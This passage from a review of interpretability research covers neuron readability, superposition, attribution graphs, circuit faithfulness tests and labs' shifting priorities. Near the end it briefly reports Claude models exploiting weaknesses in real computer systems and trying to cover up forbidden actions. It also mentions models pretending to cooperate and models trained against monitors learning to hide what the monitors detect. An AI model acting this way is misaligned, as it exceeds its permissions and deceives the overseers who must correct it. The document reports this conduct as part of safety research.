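The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), gives firmer numbers for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of the MLP neurons in this mixture-of-experts model belong to groups called experts, and the model uses only a few experts for each token. When the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. So for a typical token, most of the chosen experts' neurons hardly matter, and a circuit diagram could leave them out without losing much.

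Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model caused each strong activation and which later parts used it, then grouped the activations with similar causes and effects. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect. This evidence bears on circuits more directly than a list of the texts that activate a neuron. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

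They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. A harder test was to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token and put the predictions back into the model. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The test resembles one that Gao proposed for the goal of full understanding, but the result concerns individual neurons, and the errors could add up if thousands were replaced at once.

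Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the residual stream. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. A neuron that responds to very different texts may therefore have the same effect in all of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, one neuron makes "John" more likely both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John.

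Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, which this figure does not count. Someone tracing a circuit on a particular text would therefore seldom have to separate unrelated meanings in one neuron, but someone trying to read the weights for all texts might still find several meanings for each connection. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represent related concepts.

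The AI research organisation Transluce presented neuron-level circuits in November 2025, before either paper returned to building on neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse-autoencoder features. They found the neurons that matter for a task by using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each neuron would alter the output. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons handled steps such as identifying the state from the city, and steering those neurons changed the answer. Of the results discussed here, these are the most direct evidence that neurons can serve as parts of a circuit,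 though only for chosen tasks.

### How many neurons does one token need?

Reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from delight to irritation. The news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports several that MIT Technology Review gathered. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. All three responded before the companion paper came out.

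Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right. If most neurons have one main function, researchers have a good list of parts but may still know almost nothing about how those parts work together. Cammarata said it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The number of neurons a model needs is also a problem, because it grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the ablation of weak neurons in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. This time it fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within that limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.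 The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

Part of this increase may come from how it is measured, because larger models have lower loss and a 2.9% rise therefore allows less error in absolute terms. Even so, someone with a perfect label for every neuron would have to combine hundreds of thousands of labels for a single token. This is a much bigger problem for the strong reading of the circuits hypothesis than for the weak one, since a particular task may depend on only a hundred or so of those neurons.

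The same study found that Goodfire's test left out the shared expert, a group of neurons that the model uses on every token. With these neurons included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, though 12% are enough if all the neurons are ranked together. The basic result therefore holds in a weaker form. Despite its title, the study doesn't refute the 90% estimate, because inneratom-ai measured only how many neurons a model needs, not whether people can understand them.

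A test on typical prompts could also miss weak activations that hardly affect the average loss but are important in a few unusual prompts. Such prompts matter because researchers took up interpretability partly to explain and anticipate unexpected behavior in unfamiliar situations, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

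The evidence for readable neurons and the theory of superposition may be more compatible than they seem. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers using most of their capacity do have something like superposition, but in the residual stream rather than in the neurons. Compression is much more necessary in the stream. If each MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, a model with 50 such layers has 200 neurons for every entry, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be at right angles.

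Linsefors also thinks that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Her remaining argument comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into separate components. In the MLP layers, it found fewer active components than neurons, whereas a layer in superposition should have more. Her position is plausible and would explain why the toy model looks convincing even though so many neurons are readable. But it rests mostly on toy models and one decomposition method, so it is closer to an informed guess than an established result.

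If Linsefors is right, readable neurons do not guarantee readable circuits, because neurons in different layers are connected through the stream. In the example of three features at 120 degrees, suppose one neuron writes the first feature to the stream and a later neuron reads the second. The weight between them is −0.5 even if the two features are unrelated, and in a diagram drawn from the weights, this would look like a real inhibitory connection.

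Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights and point out that they would exist even if researchers found a perfect set of features. Many may never have any effect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had found many pairs of features that were connected by a weight but never active together across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each weight by how much it affects the output and whether that effect is helpful. In an earlier toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the model was trained to implement. A researcher who wants to recover a circuit from the weights may therefore also need to know how the model uses them on real text.

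## Evidence from large language models: do circuits hold up at scale?

Large language models have billions of weights, so researchers looking for circuits in them usually start from the activations on particular texts. They propose a circuit, change some activations while the model runs, and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

### Testing a circuit by intervention

A common test case is a sentence such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a good model completes with "Mary". To find the parts of the model responsible, researchers use activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs. In the first, the model reads the original sentence and the researchers store its activations. In the second, it reads an altered sentence that lacks the information needed for the answer, such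 as one with a third name in place of the second "John". In the third, the researchers repeat one of the earlier runs but replace a single part's activation with its activation from the other run.

A part is necessary if giving it the activation from the altered sentence ruins the answer to the original sentence, and sufficient if giving it the original activation restores the answer in the altered sentence. Researchers measure the faithfulness of a whole circuit by keeping its parts and replacing everything else, as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse models.

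A circuit's score depends on what researchers put in place of the other parts of the model. Setting their activations to zero also removes general information, such as the fact that a name should come next. Using activations from an altered sentence keeps that information, so the circuit has less to compute. Makou and colleagues found that the choice of which connections to keep can matter even more. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from each part of the circuit, including connections that the circuit itself leaves out. In Makou and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can score well largely because of connections outside it.

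### A graph for one prompt

The best-known attempt to trace circuits in a commercial model comes from Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps approximate the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and every later one. Replacing all the MLP layers with these features gives a "replacement model", whose parts are easier to interpret than the original neurons.

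The replacement is imperfect. The largest replacement for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test prompts were ones where the original predicted the next token correctly but was not very confident.

To study one prompt more exactly, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction at each layer for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, which determine the tokens each head copies from. The corrected model's output then matches the original model's exactly by construction, so the match isn't evidence for the explanation.

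This set-up makes each feature's input a simple sum, to which each earlier feature contributes its activation times a weight, as in the invented car example. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

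In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips the Texas step.

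To test the intermediate step, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which suggests that the Texas features had helped produce the original answer. Arora and colleagues found a similar step from city to state in the ordinary neurons of another model, so the step probably isn't an artifact of the transcoder.

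Arithmetic allows a more precise test because researchers can list every possible input. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found separate paths in Haiku for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Reversing the activation of the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the approximate size of the sum but calculated the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the two paths, but the explanation of the last digit is incomplete.

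Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they changed activations in both the corrected replacement model and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but increasingly different in later layers. Many of their case studies used a forgiving test, in which they changed groups of features together, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. These experiments are good evidence that the main steps in a graph are real, but much weaker evidence for each individual connection.

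### What the graphs miss

The companion paper reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Even a successful graph covers only part of what the model does. Anthropic said that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. The published examples were therefore chosen from the successes, much like the curve detectors and the simplest circuits in sparse models.

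Some of the missing computation appears in the graphs as error nodes, which stand for the corrections. They affect later features but are unexplained themselves. Haiku's largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22%, even with an average of 235 active features per token. The errors matter most on unusual text. Haiku refused a malware request typed in a jumble of misspellings and capital letters, but almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal, which a safety researcher would want to know.

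Another gap arises because the method holds attention patterns fixed. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not why the model copied from that word, which is the interesting part of an induction head. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B without explaining how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The method explains less about induction than researchers had already worked out from the weights of toy models.

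Each graph also describes only one prompt. To get a circuit that holds for all prompts, researchers would have to use the weights between features directly, and these include many interference weights. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its largest weights led to features with no clear connection to games.

They reduced the problem by taking into account how the features behave on real text. If a is the activation of the earlier feature, b that of the later one and V the weight between them, their adjusted weight is

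V × average(a × b) / average(b)

If the two features are never active together, the average of a × b is zero, and so is the adjusted weight. Many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense after this adjustment. But a tiny weight can rank highly just because its two features often occur together. The measure also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection has a real effect.

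Inhibition of this kind affects whether Haiku says it can't answer a question, because features for familiar names suppress the features that promote saying so. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but an attribution graph normally shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

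### Do connections help predict interventions?

If circuits describe how a model works, knowing a feature's connections should help people predict the effect of changing that feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) contains a small test of this, starting with two features in a model that was asked the colour of grass. Both were active on text about green and promoted words for green, so their ordinary descriptions looked alike. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

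The adjusted weights suggested why. The feature that mattered was connected to later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that represent colours in computer code. The researchers used these connections to predict that the second feature would matter for a question about the hex code for green, an effect the descriptions had not suggested. Suppressing the feature did change the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

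They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that feature. The score is the correct feature's average position, scaled from 0 (always first) to 1 (always last). Random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information given to Opus 4.7 | Average scaled rank |
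|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, a score of 0.355 puts the correct feature between second and third place on average. The connections helped, but the predictions were still poor. The test used only ten groups, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. Because the features in each group were deliberately similar, the test also can't show how much connections help with typical features. The poor scores from descriptions alone are still a useful warning that two features can look almost identical to a person but play different roles in the model.

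### One behaviour, several circuits

A circuit that passes an intervention test may not be the only one that can. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* tests this in GPT-2 on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The researchers trained a program to find a small set of connections that could do the task with all others set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

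The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of those available, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, when two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Results were similar on eight other tasks, where the two circuits shared between 5% and 11% of their combined connections. Even without the penalty, 20 searches from different random starting points produced circuits for the name task that had only 20 connections common to all of them.

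The theoretical argument starts from the fact that a transformer adds together the contributions of its parts. Thousands of connections have so many possible subsets that some with little overlap must produce nearly the same total. If the model scores the right answer well above the others, small differences between these totals won't change which answer it gives. The proof assumes that the contributions combine roughly linearly, at least for small changes.

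This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find *the* circuit for a task. But the result depends partly on how little the circuits have to reproduce. They only have to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Using another search method, the researchers compared this goal with the stricter one of matching the model's probabilities for every possible next token. On the name task, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their connections under the easier goal and 34% under the stricter one.

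One circuit in the study shows how misleading the easier goal can be. It has three connections, which run from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output, and it outputs the right name 86.7% of the time. Nothing in the circuit controls which words the head attends to, so it can't be identifying who gave the drink to whom. It may be doing little more than counting names, since the wrong name appears twice in the sentence and the right one only once. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model barely affects accuracy, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%.

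Makou and colleagues suggest that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Their paper shares an author, Jingcheng Niu, with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of tokens and must continue it when it reappears, much as an induction head does. Using tokens that ranged from rare to common, they extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

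Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and vice versa, which suggests that the differences were not due to specialisation. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by circuits for most frequencies achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between frequencies also showed that the activations were interchangeable.

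Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect real differences by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised answer after another. The tests correctly distinguished the two mechanisms, but they could still have missed differences between individual features or token positions in the copying task, because the circuits consisted of connections between whole components.

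Both papers report that a search can return many valid circuits for one behaviour. Makou and colleagues' results suggest that some of these are different partial descriptions of the same computation, which makes the problem less serious. But they tested a different task, so it isn't clear whether the low-overlap circuits for Mary and John also share one mechanism. To find out, someone would need to check whether activations in those circuits are interchangeable too.

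The circuit a search finds can also depend on the examples used. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that one widely used method chose different connections when the researchers changed only the names in the sentences. When they split the sentences by the order of the names, the program found accurate circuits without any of the three connections described above for each order, but not for both orders together. Some methods can certify that a search would return the same parts after a limited change to its examples. These methods make circuits more stable, but they don't show that a circuit is unique or that people have interpreted it correctly.

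### Why laboratories changed their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning away from full reverse-engineering. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on practical tasks such as finding a model's hidden goal, and try simple methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. It also thought most existing techniques struggled with large models that act over many steps in complex environments, where the important behaviour now occurs.

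Gao defends the ambitious approach in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, which gives his own view, not OpenAI's. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugger. Understanding the mechanism matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might only be pretending to cooperate. Gao also argues that understanding why a safety method works gives people a better chance of knowing whether it will work on future systems.

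He sees progress too. In 2022, the published circuit for the Mary and John task had more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, and left the MLP layers unexplained. Circuits in weight-sparse models now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. As Gao acknowledges, the comparison isn't quite fair, because his group trained its models to be simple.

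The commenter who thought that AI systems hold too much detail for any person to understand had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough. They had become less optimistic because other parts of a model often compensate when someone removes one. Another defended the ambitious work, arguing that simpler monitoring methods may stop working if developers train models against them, because this training rewards models for hiding what the methods detect.

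*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a change in priorities at Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done the most to extend circuits to large models. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the year before the update, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

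Lindsey gives mostly practical reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only their outputs may miss bad behaviour. Claude models have also exploited weaknesses in real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team now helps investigate such cases.

These decisions don't refute the circuits hypothesis. A laboratory could believe that people can eventually understand most of a network and still choose other work because the full explanation would come too late. Lindsey's reasons are mainly of this kind, so they provide little evidence about whether the hypothesis is true. Google DeepMind's disappointment is more relevant, because the strong reading requires that people can understand the circuits, and experienced researchers found this harder than they had hoped. But slow progress could also come from poor tools,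 so it is weaker evidence than a specific mechanism that researchers tried and failed to explain.
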